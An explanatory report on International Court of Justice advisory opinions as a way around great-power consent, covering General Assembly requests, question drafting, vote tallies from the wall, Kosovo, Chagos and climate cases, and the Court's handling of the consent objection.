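# ICJ advisory opinions as a route around great-power consent

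## How the Court can give an opinion without a state's consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations. It decides lawsuits between states, known as contentious cases, and gives advisory opinions, which are answers to legal questions from UN bodies. The Court can hear a contentious case only if the states that are parties to it have consented, and its judgment binds them. An advisory opinion is not binding, and the Court can give one even when the state most concerned objects.

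An advisory opinion is often all the Court can offer a government with a grievance against a great power (here, chiefly one of the five permanent members of the Security Council). Since 2003 the General Assembly has asked for opinions on Israel's wall in the West Bank, Britain's control of the Chagos Islands, Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory and the climate obligations of all states, and the Court has answered each time. The Assembly could use the same procedure to ask whether a state may attack another country's AI program because of a future danger.

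### Consent in lawsuits between states

Only states can be parties to a contentious case. All UN members are automatically parties to the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the treaty that lays down the Court's powers and procedure, but that alone does not mean they can be sued there. Under the consent principle, no state has to submit a dispute to judges unless it agrees. A state can agree in three ways under Article 36 of the Statute.

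The simplest way for states to consent is a special agreement, in which two states jointly refer an existing dispute to the Court. A state can also consent in advance through a clause in a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* gives the example of Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets one party take another to the Court over that convention. Such a clause covers only disputes about its own treaty, and states can sometimes opt out of it when they join, as the United States and China did with Article IX.

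The broadest form of consent is an optional declaration under Article 36, paragraph 2, in which a government accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has made the same declaration. In July 2024 the United Nations' list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, included 74 states, out of 193 UN members. Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France cancelled its declaration on 10 January 1974, while facing a case before the Court over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States cancelled its own on 7 October 1985, while facing a case over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. China's declaration dated from 1946, before the Communists took power, and in December 1972 Beijing informed the UN that it did not recognise it. Russia does not appear on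 the list.

Britain's acceptance is also narrower than it looks. The current text, on the ICJ's page *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes with any current or former member of the Commonwealth, which rules out Mauritius, the claimant to the Chagos Islands. It excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers consent and join the case. It also requires a claimant to give six months' notice, but Britain can amend or withdraw the declaration with immediate effect, so it could block a claim during the notice period. The government's statement to Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2017), linked the 2017 changes to the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament. Britain had won that case on jurisdiction in October 2016, and ministers wanted the arguments behind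 the win written into the declaration.

A claimant cannot easily get around another state's lack of consent. According to an ICJ handbook, under rules dating from 1978, the Court does not list a case against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction unless that state then agrees. Suing a great power's smaller ally may also fail, because the Court will not decide a case between two willing states if the legal interests of an absent third state are the very subject of the case. The international lawyers Akande and Tzanakopoulos (2017) describe this rule, which goes back to the *Monetary Gold* judgment of 1954, in *Can the International Court of Justice Decide on the Chagos Islands Advisory Proceedings*.

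The Court also cannot enforce its own judgments. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, but the Council has never used its power to give effect to a judgment, according to the Harvard Law School briefing *The Relationship between the SC and the ICJ* (HLS PILAC, 2024). A permanent member can veto any attempt, as the United States did in 1986 after losing to Nicaragua, which is one more reason states look for another route.

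### Who may ask, and why no veto applies

Neither of the two provisions on which the Court's advisory function rests requires any state's consent. Article 96 of the United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council request an opinion on any legal question. Article 65 of the Statute says the Court "may" answer a request from a body with authority under the Charter to make one.

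The Assembly can also authorise other UN organs and agencies to request opinions, but only on legal questions within the scope of their own activities. According to the ICJ press release *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024), the authorised bodies at the end of 2024 were two other UN organs, one subsidiary organ of the Assembly, one related organisation and 15 specialised agencies. In November 2023, the Governing Body of one of these agencies, the International Labour Organization (ILO), requested an opinion on the right to strike, according to the Court's announcement on ELW Network's *ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026).

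A state cannot request an advisory opinion itself. *Lawmaking through Advisory Opinions*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, explains this restriction as a safeguard for the contentious procedure, because states cannot use opinions as a substitute for suing if only bodies that can never be parties to a lawsuit may request them. The safeguard is weaker in practice, since a state that wants an opinion can draft a request resolution, which puts the question to the Court, and seek enough votes for it in the General Assembly.

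The veto exists only in the Security Council. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a Council decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes out of 15 and the agreement of the permanent members. In the Assembly, Article 18 gives each member one vote. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the members present and voting, and one on an important question needs two-thirds. In April 2026, for example, China and Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (Raman, Win and Unnikrishnan, 2026, in *UN Updates*). On 20 May, the Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the Court's climate opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it (allAfrica, 2026) but could not block it.

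The General Assembly has also requested more advisory opinions than any other body. In a speech published by the ICJ, a President of the Court said the Assembly had requested 16 of the first 26 opinions and the Security Council one.

The judges first check that they have jurisdiction, which requires that the requesting body has authority to ask and that the question is a legal one. The second condition is easy to meet. Puma (2019) explains in *Preliminary Questions in the ICJ Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences* that the Court accepts any question that can be answered on the basis of law, and that it has always dismissed the objection that a question is too political. The judges then consider whether they should answer, because the word "may" in Article 65 leaves them a choice. They have said they will decline only for "compelling reasons", and they had never done so when the international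 lawyer Karin Oellers-Frahm surveyed the practice.

At this second stage, a state can raise the consent objection, which is the argument that an answer would decide its dispute without its agreement. The Court starts from the position that every UN member has already consented in a general way, which Akande and Tzanakopoulos trace to a 1975 opinion on Western Sahara. By joining, a state accepted the Charter and the Statute, and with them the power of UN bodies to ask for legal advice.

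### From the request to the reading

On 19 December 2024 the Assembly voted to ask the Court about Israel's obligations towards UN agencies and aid deliveries in the Palestinian territory. The UN Secretary-General sent the request in a letter dated 20 December, and the Court's registry received it on 23 December. The ICJ's guide *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) describes what happens from that point.

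The Registrar, who runs the Court's administration, gives notice of the request to every state entitled to appear before the Court, which includes all UN members. The body that made the request sends a dossier of relevant documents, and the Court posts it online. The Court usually issues an order within days, naming the states and international organisations likely to have useful information and setting deadlines for them. A state or organisation not named in the order can write to the Registrar and ask to take part. Non-governmental organisations may send in papers uninvited, but these stay outside the case file, and states can cite them only as they would any other publication.

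Governments then file written statements in English or French. In some cases the Court allows a second round of written comments, but only from those that filed in the first. Both stay confidential during the written phase, and the Court can publish the statements once hearings open. The hearings are normally public, and a state that skipped the written phase may still speak. In the climate proceedings, 91 states and entities filed statements, the most in any advisory case according to the Congressional Research Service.

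Advisory proceedings have no claimant or defendant. A state whose conduct is under discussion can argue that the Court should decline the request, argue the substance, do both or stay away. The Court can proceed whatever the state chooses. After the hearings, the judges deliberate and draft as they would for a judgment. They decide by majority, read the opinion in open court and publish it on the Court's website.

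The process is slow. The climate request took from April 2023 to July 2025, and the ILO's request took about 30 months. The Court took ten months to answer the request of December 2024, which the Assembly had marked "the utmost urgency". In a contentious case, the judges can order interim measures to protect the parties' rights while they deliberate. They cannot do this for an advisory request, which has no parties, so the conduct in question can continue until the Court gives its opinion and afterwards.

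### What "not binding" means

An advisory opinion creates no new obligation for anyone, including the body that requested it, and nobody can enforce it. Article 94 of the Charter requires a state to comply only with decisions in cases to which it is a party, and the winner can go to the Security Council only in such cases. *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, a fact sheet from the Court's information department available from the Israel Democracy Institute, notes, however, that some instruments make an opinion binding in advance. One is the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the UN, under which the UN and a member state in dispute with it must accept the Court's opinion as decisive.

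The rules that the Court applies in an opinion can bind states even though the opinion itself does not. They come mostly from treaties and from custom (a general practice that states accept as law), and they may have bound states long before anyone requested the opinion. For example, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (UN Geneva, 2026) reports that the Court answered a request from the ILO on 21 May 2026. It found, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, though it did not define how far that right extends. The opinion added the Court's reading of the convention but did not change what the convention requires of governments that have ratified it. A government that dislikes this reading can truthfully reply that the opinion does not bind it, but the convention still does, so the government also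 has to explain why ten judges misread the convention.

How much weight such a reading should carry is debatable. Rüdiger Wolfrum, a former president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, defines an advisory opinion as "authoritative but, in principle, non-binding". Azevedo went a little further in *Separate Opinion by Judge Azevedo*, written in the Court's early years. He argued that an opinion lacks the finality of a judgment but keeps the moral consequences that come with the Court's standing, and even some legal consequences. The Assembly's resolution of May 2026 took a similar position. Raman and colleagues report that it affirmed the climate opinion as an authoritative contribution to clarifying existing law.

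Governments and courts that did not request an advisory opinion can still rely on it. *Lawmaking through Advisory Opinions* describes an objection from John Bassett Moore, a judge on the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. He argued that giving advice the asker was free to reject would put a court below a conciliation tribunal. That is a fair worry about the Court's dignity, but it takes into account only what the asker does with the opinion.

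An opinion also differs from a General Assembly resolution, although the two often travel together.

| | Advisory opinion | Judgment | General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An authorised UN body | One state, or two by agreement | Member states that propose a draft |
| Consent of the state concerned | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Who decides | Judges, on the law | Judges, on the law | Governments, by vote |
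| Effect on states | No new obligation; the rules it sets out may already bind | Binds the parties, in that case only | Generally a recommendation |
| Enforcement | None | Possible through the Security Council, subject to the veto | None |

After the Court gives an opinion, the Assembly often adopts a resolution that endorses the Court's answer and calls on states to act on it. This does not make the opinion binding, because under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter the Assembly can discuss and recommend but cannot bind states.

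### Duties of states outside the dispute

Some of the rules that the Court sets out in an opinion apply to states outside the dispute. These third-state duties require them not to recognise an unlawful situation and not to help maintain it. The UN's International Law Commission, in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, tied these duties to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the ban on aggression. An ordinary breach of a trade treaty does not trigger them. The Court has relied more on obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all other states. According to Puma, such obligations protect the values at stake in the Chagos request, which concerned decolonisation and self-determination.

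If one state seizes a province from its neighbour, a third state that had no part in the invasion may not sign a treaty that treats the province as the invader's territory, or supply equipment that helps the invader hold on to it. The Court applied this reasoning in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which the Security Council had requested. It found that UN members had to recognise South Africa's presence in Namibia as illegal and avoid dealings with South Africa that implied otherwise.

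These duties, too, exist whether or not the Court has given an opinion. But a government deciding whether to license an arms export or let an ally use an airbase may not know, or may prefer not to know, whether the situation it would be supporting is unlawful. An opinion makes it harder for that government to claim ignorance, even if the state responsible for the situation never agreed to appear before the Court.

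## Writing the question and winning the General Assembly vote

A government that wants an advisory opinion has to write a question the Court can usefully answer, choose a General Assembly session in which to introduce it, and win the vote. These tasks conflict, because a question pointed enough to trouble a great power also puts off governments that depend on that power, while a milder one may produce an answer the sponsor cannot use.

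### Lawfulness, consequences or obligations

The simplest question the Assembly can put to the Court is whether something is lawful. In 1994 it asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". In 2008 it asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia was "in accordance with international law". This wording is easy to defend in debate because it seems to prejudge nothing, but the judges can answer yes or no and say nothing more. Absolute wording is also risky. Because the 1994 question covered "any circumstance", the judges had to consider the most extreme case, a state fighting for its survival, and they reached no definite conclusion about it.

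A request about legal consequences goes further. The UN General Assembly (2003) used this form when it asked about Israel's barrier in the West Bank: "What are the legal consequences arising from the construction of the wall". To answer, the judges had to decide whether the wall was lawful, and they could then say what Israel and other states had to do about it. The sponsors also wrote much of their own case into the question. They called Israel "the occupying Power", placed the wall in occupied territory that included East Jerusalem, and pointed the Court to a report by the UN Secretary-General for the facts. The sponsors of the 2022 request on the occupation as a whole were bolder. In the UN General Assembly's *Israeli practices affecting the human rights of the Palestinian people*, they treated the violation of Palestinian self-determination as a fact by asking about the consequences of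 Israel's "ongoing violation" of that right. They also asked about the consequences for all other states and the UN, which is the wording most worth defending for a sponsor that mainly wants the Court to spell out third-state duties.

The mildest kind of question is about what states are obliged to do. In 2023 the Assembly asked about the duties of all states to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and about the legal consequences for any that had caused significant harm "by their acts and omissions". The question named no country, and a European Union representative said after the adoption that the text did not prejudge whether anyone had broken the law. A question about obligations can also target a single state. In its December 2024 request on aid and UN agencies, the Assembly asked what Israel must do both as an occupying power and as a UN member (United Nations, 2024). A government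 can vote for such a question without accusing Israel of anything, but the sponsor risks that the judges will list the duties without saying who has broken them.

The sponsors of the 2017 Chagos request combined two forms of question. They asked whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been "lawfully completed" in 1968, after Britain had detached the islands, and what consequences followed from Britain's continued administration of them. They did not ask who owned the islands. Puma considers this framing the foundation of the case, because the Assembly had dealt with decolonisation for decades, whereas a question about title would have looked like a private dispute between Britain and Mauritius. The sponsors also listed the law they wanted the Court to apply, including a 1965 resolution in which the Assembly had asked Britain not to dismember Mauritius. Britain and Australia told the Court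 that the real issue was sovereignty, but the judges treated the request as a matter of decolonisation.

Drafters do not have complete control over the question, because the Court can interpret or even reformulate it to find what it called in 1980 "the true legal question under consideration". Puma recounts that the Court once described a request as "at once infelicitously expressed and vague" and still worked out what it meant. In the Chagos proceedings, it repeated that unclear drafting does not deprive it of jurisdiction. Vague wording is therefore unlikely to defeat a request, but it leaves the judges to choose the subject. It also gives dissenting judges grounds to object. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, Oda (1996) opposed answering the nuclear request partly because he thought the question inadequate and the statement of reasons behind it insufficient.

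### Kosovo's narrow question

Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008. By October, 48 countries had recognised it, including 22 of the European Union's 27 members. Serbia wanted to prevent further recognitions, so it drafted a one-sentence question on its own and brought it to the Assembly on 8 October. The United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Seek International Court of Justice Ruling* (2008) covers the debate. Serbia's foreign minister, Vuk Jeremić, called the text the "lowest common denominator" of members' positions and saw no need for changes. Britain regretted that Serbia had allowed so little debate on the wording, and Albania objected that "unilateral declaration of independence" was a biased term.

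The short question succeeded in winning votes. Jeremić presented it as a matter of any state's right to put a "simple, basic question" to the Court, which governments could support without taking a side on Kosovo. Spain, Greece, Cyprus, Romania and Slovakia, the five EU members that had not recognised Kosovo, all voted in favour. The Assembly adopted the request by 77 votes to six, with 74 abstentions.

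In its opinion of 22 July 2010, the Court saw no need to reformulate Serbia's question, which it called "narrow and specific" (quoted in JURIST's *Limitations of the ICJ Opinion on Kosovo*, 2010). The judges noted that the Assembly had not asked about the declaration's legal consequences or whether Kosovo had become a state. Governments had argued at length about self-determination and territorial integrity, but the Court found it unnecessary to resolve those arguments. It concluded by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law, essentially because international law contains no general ban on declaring independence.

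The wording also failed Serbia because it did not settle who had issued the declaration. Serbia's question attributed it to Kosovo's "Provisional Institutions", which operated under a legal framework the UN had set up and could hardly have had the power to end it. The Court treated the attribution as an open question and decided that those who issued the declaration had acted outside that framework, as representatives of Kosovo's people. This removed one of the best grounds for finding a violation.

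Serbia therefore obtained an opinion that its opponents could quote, on a point less important than the ones it had left out. A question about consequences might have led the judges to consider statehood and the legality of recognition, where Serbia had stronger arguments, but it would probably have won fewer votes and could have ended in a worse defeat. Later in 2010, Serbia and the 27 EU members sponsored a resolution that acknowledged the opinion and welcomed the EU's offer to help the two sides talk. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Consensus Resolution, General Assembly Acknowledges World Court Opinion on Kosovo*.

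### Regular or emergency session

Most sponsors use the Assembly's regular session, which opens each September. The Assembly can still take up business many months later, as it did with the Chagos request in June 2017. A draft can go straight to the full Assembly, as the Chagos draft did, or pass through one of the main committees first.

The committee route can help a sponsor because the request can be added to a resolution that states already support. In 2022 the Palestinians and their allies added the request on the occupation as a new paragraph in a resolution on Israeli practices that the Assembly's Fourth Committee handled regularly. The UN General Assembly's verbatim record shows how this helped keep some votes. Portugal doubted that members had discussed the request enough or that this was the right resolution for it, but voted in favour because it agreed with the text as a whole.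 Mongolia also voted in favour, while recording reservations about the new paragraph. One drawback is that a government may dislike something else in the resolution. Britain also objected to the text's description of a Jerusalem holy site in purely Islamic terms. And because the committee votes first, opponents learn who supports the request and have time to lobby them before the final vote.

The alternative is an emergency special session, which the Assembly created in 1950 through its Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution applies when the Security Council fails to act on a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly may then take up the matter itself and recommend collective measures. If it is not sitting, any nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can call it into session within 24 hours, and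 no permanent member can veto the call.

The request on the wall is the only one discussed here that came from an emergency session. That session, the tenth, began in 1997, after the Council had twice failed to adopt a resolution on an Israeli settlement near East Jerusalem. The Assembly adjourned it "temporarily" each time rather than closing it, so that members could have it reconvened whenever they wanted. In October 2003, after the Council had failed to act on the wall, the Assembly used the session to demand that Israel stop building and asked the Secretary-General to report. When he found that Israel had not complied, Arab states had the session reconvened to vote on asking the Court for an opinion.

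According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Requesting International Court of Justice*, Israel's ambassador, Dan Gillerman, protested that the session violated the conditions of Uniting for Peace, in part because nobody had raised the idea of an advisory opinion in the Council. The Court rejected this objection in 2004. It found that the Council had failed to act on the wall and that the Assembly could adopt any resolution within the subject of the session and its own powers, including a request to the Court. It was irrelevant whether anyone had first proposed the request to the Council.

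Sponsors may worry about Article 12 of the Charter in either kind of session. While the Security Council is exercising its functions in a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations on it unless the Council asks. The Court has read this limit narrowly. In 2004 it said that a request for an opinion is not in itself a recommendation about a dispute. The International Court of Justice (2010) added in the Kosovo case that Article 12 does not bar the Assembly from acting on threats to peace that are before the Council. Article 12 has not stopped a request for an opinion, though it matters more for a follow-up resolution, which normally contains recommendations.

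An emergency session therefore helps a sponsor that is in a hurry or wants to draw attention to the Council's deadlock, but few sponsors need one just to get a question to the Court.

### How many votes a request needs

| Request | Adopted | Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Opinion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 15 Dec 1994 | 49/75 K | 78 | 43 | 38 | 8 July 1996 | 19 |
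| Israel's wall | 8 Dec 2003 | ES-10/14 | 90 | 8 | 74 | 9 July 2004 | 7 |
| Kosovo | 8 Oct 2008 | 63/3 | 77 | 6 | 74 | 22 July 2010 | 21 |
| Chagos Islands | 22 June 2017 | 71/292 | 94 | 15 | 65 | 25 Feb 2019 | 20 |
| Israeli occupation | 30 Dec 2022 | 77/247 | 87 | 26 | 53 | 19 July 2024 | 19 |
| Climate obligations | 29 Mar 2023 | 77/276 | No vote | No vote | No vote | 23 July 2025 | 28 |
| Israel's duties to UN agencies | 19 Dec 2024 | 79/232 | 137 | 12 | 22 | 22 Oct 2025 | 10 |

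Each wait runs from the Assembly's decision to the reading of the opinion, rounded to the nearest month. The two shortest followed requests in which the Assembly asked the Court to act urgently.

Article 18 of the Charter lists the questions that need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, including recommendations on international peace and security but not requests for advisory opinions. The Assembly's practice fits this reading. It adopted the nuclear request with the support of 78 of the 121 states that voted yes or no, or 64 per cent, just short of two-thirds, according to the vote record in the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994). Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against, and China did not vote.

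Every other recorded vote in the table cleared two-thirds, and a careful sponsor will aim for that. Under Article 18, the Assembly can decide by a simple majority that a further category of question requires two-thirds, so opponents could try to impose that threshold. The sponsor may also need the larger majority later. The follow-up resolution on the occupation passed in September 2024 "by a two-thirds majority", according to the United Nations' *Diverging on How Best to Resolve Crisis* (2024).

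Abstentions make both majorities easier to reach, because the Assembly counts only yes and no votes. With 74 states abstaining, the sponsors of the wall request needed yes votes from far fewer than half of the UN's 191 members, and they got 90. None of the recorded votes before 2024 drew yes votes from half of the membership at the time.

### Sponsors and their allies

A small state does better when a regional group puts its request forward. Mauritius wanted the Chagos opinion, but Congo introduced the draft for the African Group. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court’s Advisory Opinion* also records support from the Non-Aligned Movement and southern Africa's regional organisation. Indonesia introduced the nuclear request for the Non-Aligned Movement, and Kuwait later introduced the wall request for the Arab Group. In 2022 Namibia presented the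 draft on the occupation for 14 sponsors, including the State of Palestine, and 18 more states joined them.

Vanuatu prepared the climate request with more care than any of these. The idea came from law students in the Pacific. Vanuatu built a core group of 17 countries from various regions, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023). The group debated the question at length before showing a draft to other members in November 2022, and several rounds of consultation followed. By the day of the decision the draft had 132 co-sponsors, according to JURIST's *UN seeks International Court of Justice opinion on climate obligations* (2023), and nobody called for a vote.

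The resolution passed by consensus, but some states had reservations. The United States said that diplomacy was a better route and that such a broad question might not help diplomatic efforts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*. Iran complained that the core group had rejected its proposal to ask about circumstances that excuse a state from acting. But neither wanted to be seen voting against a text that two-thirds of the membership had sponsored. Vanuatu's method relied on a question addressed to every state, which few governments find threatening, so it is hard to copy for a request aimed at one great power.

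The request on UN agencies offers a closer model for a contested subject. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and the Secretary-General wrote to the Assembly asking for guidance, according to UNU-CPR's *Request for an Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026). The Assembly voted less than two months later. The UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) lists Norway, Ireland, Spain and Slovenia among the sponsors, alongside Arab, African, Asian and Latin American states. The request won 50 more votes than the one on the occupation had two years earlier. The milder wording and the European sponsors probably helped, but the vote totals don't show how much, because the war in Gaza had also changed opinion in the meantime and members had a direct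 interest in protecting the UN's own staff.

### Lobbying against a request

The state whose conduct is in question usually starts by offering talks. Mauritius's allies delayed the Chagos draft so that Britain and Mauritius could negotiate, and the two held three rounds of talks from September 2016. Britain offered joint management of all the islands except Diego Garcia, where it runs a military base with the United States. When that failed, Britain asked the sponsors to withdraw the draft and urged other governments to vote no. Opponents called the request a "back-door" way to the Court. Britain lost the vote badly, with little support even from its neighbours. It was then negotiating its exit from the European Union, and of the other 27 members, 22 abstained and Cyprus voted for the request, according to a news report reposted by Human Rights Voices.

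Israel had more success in 2022. The draft on the occupation passed in committee on 11 November by 98 votes to 17, with 52 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *Israeli practices and settlement activities affecting the rights of the Palestinian people* (2022) shows. Prime Minister Yair Lapid then contacted more than 50 leaders, according to a *Times of Israel* report in Human Rights Voices' *U.N. asks world court to weigh in on Israeli ‘occupation’ and ‘annexation’* (2022). By 30 December support had fallen to 87 and opposition had risen to 26. Kenya had moved from yes to no, Brazil from yes to abstention and Britain from abstention to no. Ukraine, which had voted yes in committee, did not vote. Some of these governments may have had reasons of their own, but a net loss of 11 supporters in seven weeks is large given that the question had not become more demanding.

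Israel could not expect to defeat the draft, but it had reason to keep lobbying. An Israeli diplomat told JNS (*UNGA adopts resolution calling for ICJ opinion on Judea and Samaria*) that the number of states opposed would affect how people viewed the opinion and how much influence it had. The diplomat was referring to the politics after the opinion. The margin makes no difference in court, since the judges said in 1996 that they do not consider how votes on a request were distributed.

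### What abstentions mean

After the vote on the wall, Israel's representative pointed out that more than half of the membership had not voted for the request, and called the result a moral victory. That treats every abstention as opposition, which does not match what the abstaining governments said. Two months earlier, 144 states had voted for a European Union text demanding that Israel stop building the wall and reverse what it had built. In December the Union's members abstained because they thought a court case would not help restart talks. Cyprus, which was about to join, abstained for the sake of European unity. Canada objected to the timing. Japan and Switzerland abstained while repeating that they opposed the wall.

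Singapore had a more lawyerly reason, which applies to many requests. The Assembly had already declared that the wall departed from the 1949 armistice line and broke international law. If it asked the Court about the wall, it might appear unsure of its own decision. The Arab Group answered this objection by asking about the legal consequences of the breach, which the Assembly had not settled, and other sponsors can do the same.

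The abstentions on Chagos followed the same pattern. Germany said its abstention did not express a legal view. China and Indonesia supported decolonisation but wanted Britain and Mauritius to keep talking. Many governments that abstain approve of the likely answer but dislike going to the Court for it, or do not want to offend a powerful friend before they have to. After the Court gives its opinion, supporting the result becomes easier. The follow-up resolution on Chagos won 116 votes, 22 more than the request, and the one on the occupation won 124, 37 more than its request.

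### Requests that go wrong before the Court answers

Some proposals never reach a vote. In 1993 the Non-Aligned Movement brought a draft on nuclear weapons to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, but did not press for a vote after nuclear powers strongly resisted. The movement succeeded a year later. In 2011 Palau announced that it would seek an opinion on climate change, but the Assembly did not vote to request one until Vanuatu brought its draft 12 years later.

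A sponsor can also choose the wrong body. In May 1993 the World Health Organization's member states voted to ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. On 8 July 1996 the Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to three, because the question fell outside the organisation's activities. The WHO's work on the health effects of nuclear weapons does not depend on whether their use is legal. On the same day the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, which faces no such limit.

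## Answering the objection that the request evades consent

A state that loses the vote in the General Assembly can still ask the judges not to answer. It usually relies on the consent objection, which runs as follows:

1. No state has to let judges settle its disputes unless it agrees.
2. The request concerns a dispute between two states, and one of them has not agreed.
3. An answer would settle that dispute in substance, even though it is only advice.
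4. The Court should therefore decline the request.

Governments and judges agree that the Court needs states' consent to decide a lawsuit between them, but they disagree about whether this rule also limits advisory opinions, when a dispute counts as purely between two states, and how much an advisory opinion settles. The Court's predecessor accepted the consent objection in 1923, but the present Court has never declined a request because of it.

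### Eastern Carelia, the only refusal

Eastern Carelia was a Russian province on the Finnish border. When the two countries made peace in October 1920, the Russian delegation added a declaration about the province's autonomy. Finland maintained that the declaration bound Russia. Russia replied that it had offered the declaration only as information and that the province was an internal matter. Finland took the question to the League of Nations, which Russia had not joined. In April 1923 the League's Council asked for an advisory opinion on whether Russia had an obligation to Finland, and Russia sent a telegram refusing to take part.

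The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) declined to answer, mainly because Russia had not consented. The League could deal with a non-member's dispute only if that state accepted its involvement, a rule the judges derived from the basic principle that states are independent. They also doubted that they could establish what the two delegations had agreed in 1920 without evidence from both sides. The Council wanted only advice, but the judges thought that answering "would be substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties".

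Objecting states have relied on this reasoning ever since, but the refusal was narrower than it sounds. The judges said they did not need to decide whether every request about a pending dispute requires the parties' consent. Four of the 11 thought the Court could have given an opinion. According to Burton's *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle*, Judge Moore later read the decision as implying that the result might have been different if Russia had been a League member.

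When the United States considered joining the Permanent Court in the 1920s, it demanded that the Court never take up an advisory request touching a dispute in which the United States had or claimed an interest, unless it consented. The Court's member states replied that the Eastern Carelia precedent already gave it enough protection, and the United States never joined.

In the League's time it was natural to equate an opinion with a settlement. Of the 27 opinions the Permanent Court delivered, 17 concerned existing disputes between states, by Crespi Reghizzi's count in *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Jurisdiction, Dispute Settlement and State Consent* (2021). Sometimes the governments in dispute themselves asked the Council to refer their case to the Court. Crespi Reghizzi argues that the function of opinions changed radically under the United Nations, which makes the 1923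 refusal a weak guide to the present Court.

### Advice to the UN body, not to the parties

The present Court first faced the objection in 1950. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had signed peace treaties after the Second World War that guaranteed human rights and provided for commissions to settle disputes. Some Allied powers accused them of violating those rights. The three governments denied it and refused to appoint members to the commissions, so the General Assembly asked the Court whether they had to. None of the three was a UN member at the time, and all opposed the proceedings.

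In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), the International Court of Justice replied that the objection confused the rules for lawsuits with the rules for advice. Because an opinion advises the UN body that requested it and does not bind the states in the dispute, no state, "whether a Member of the United Nations or not", could prevent the Court from giving one. This went well beyond the position in 1923, when Russia's absence from the League had been central to the Permanent Court's refusal to give an opinion.

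The judges also reasoned, more cautiously, that an answer could not compromise either side's legal position, because the Assembly had asked only whether the treaties' procedure for settling disputes applied, and the commissions would still decide whether anyone had violated human rights. Even so, three of the 14 judges thought the Court should have declined to answer, according to its communiqué.

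Since then, a state's lack of consent has mattered only to whether there are "compelling reasons" for the Court to refuse to answer, not to whether it has the power to answer. The judges presume in favour of answering, because they regard an answer as the Court's contribution to the work of the UN, but they may refuse in order to protect the Court's integrity as a judicial body. The standard is otherwise vague. *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions* (Priess 2026) notes that Judge Mohamed Bennouna complained in the Kosovo case that the Court had never made clear what it meant by "compelling reasons".

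### The Western Sahara test

The Court came closest to defining the limit in the case of Western Sahara, a Spanish colony that Morocco claimed. In September 1974 Morocco proposed that the two countries submit the dispute to the Court jointly, and Spain did not reply. That December the General Assembly asked the Court whether the territory had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it and, if not, what legal ties it had then had with Morocco and Mauritania, which was also a claimant. Spain protested that a majority vote had given Morocco the hearing that Spain had refused it.

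The judges agreed that Spain had not consented. Spain had abstained on the request and argued its case in court, but it had objected throughout, and the judges did not treat either step as consent. A government can therefore contest the substance without giving up its objection.

In the International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara* (1975), the judges then set the test they still cite. Giving an opinion would be improper if it "would have the effect of circumventing the principle" that a state need not allow judges to settle its disputes without its consent. They found that this request passed the test, for four reasons:

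- The controversy had arisen in the Assembly's own debates. Spain told the UN in 1958 that its African territories were Spanish provinces, and Morocco recorded its objection there.
- The Assembly had asked about more than Morocco's proposal covered. It had included Mauritania's ties and the UN's rules on decolonisation, which put the matter in "a broader frame of reference" than one dispute.
- The Assembly wanted the answer in order to decide its own policy on decolonising the territory.
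- The question was about Morocco's rights at the time of colonisation, so an answer would not affect Spain's present rights as the administering power.

The International Court of Justice decided by 13 votes to three to answer. It accepted that there was a dispute, and had allowed Morocco to appoint an extra judge to the bench, a right that normally belongs to parties in a lawsuit. It chose to answer because the dispute was also part of the Assembly's business and an answer would not change Spain's current position.

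### When a dispute is also the UN's business

In the later cases the Court kept the idea of a wider frame but dropped the safeguard for present rights. In 2003 the Assembly asked about a wall that Israel was still building, so any useful answer would concern Israel's current conduct. Israel called this a contentious matter between itself and the Palestinians that it had not agreed to submit. The judges replied that the wall directly concerned the UN, which has powers over international peace and a special responsibility for Palestine dating back to the League's mandate and the UN's 1947 partition plan. They also left it to the Assembly to decide whether it needed the opinion. Judge Rosalyn Higgins voted to answer but, as Priess reports, thought the Court was revising its earlier case law rather than applying it.

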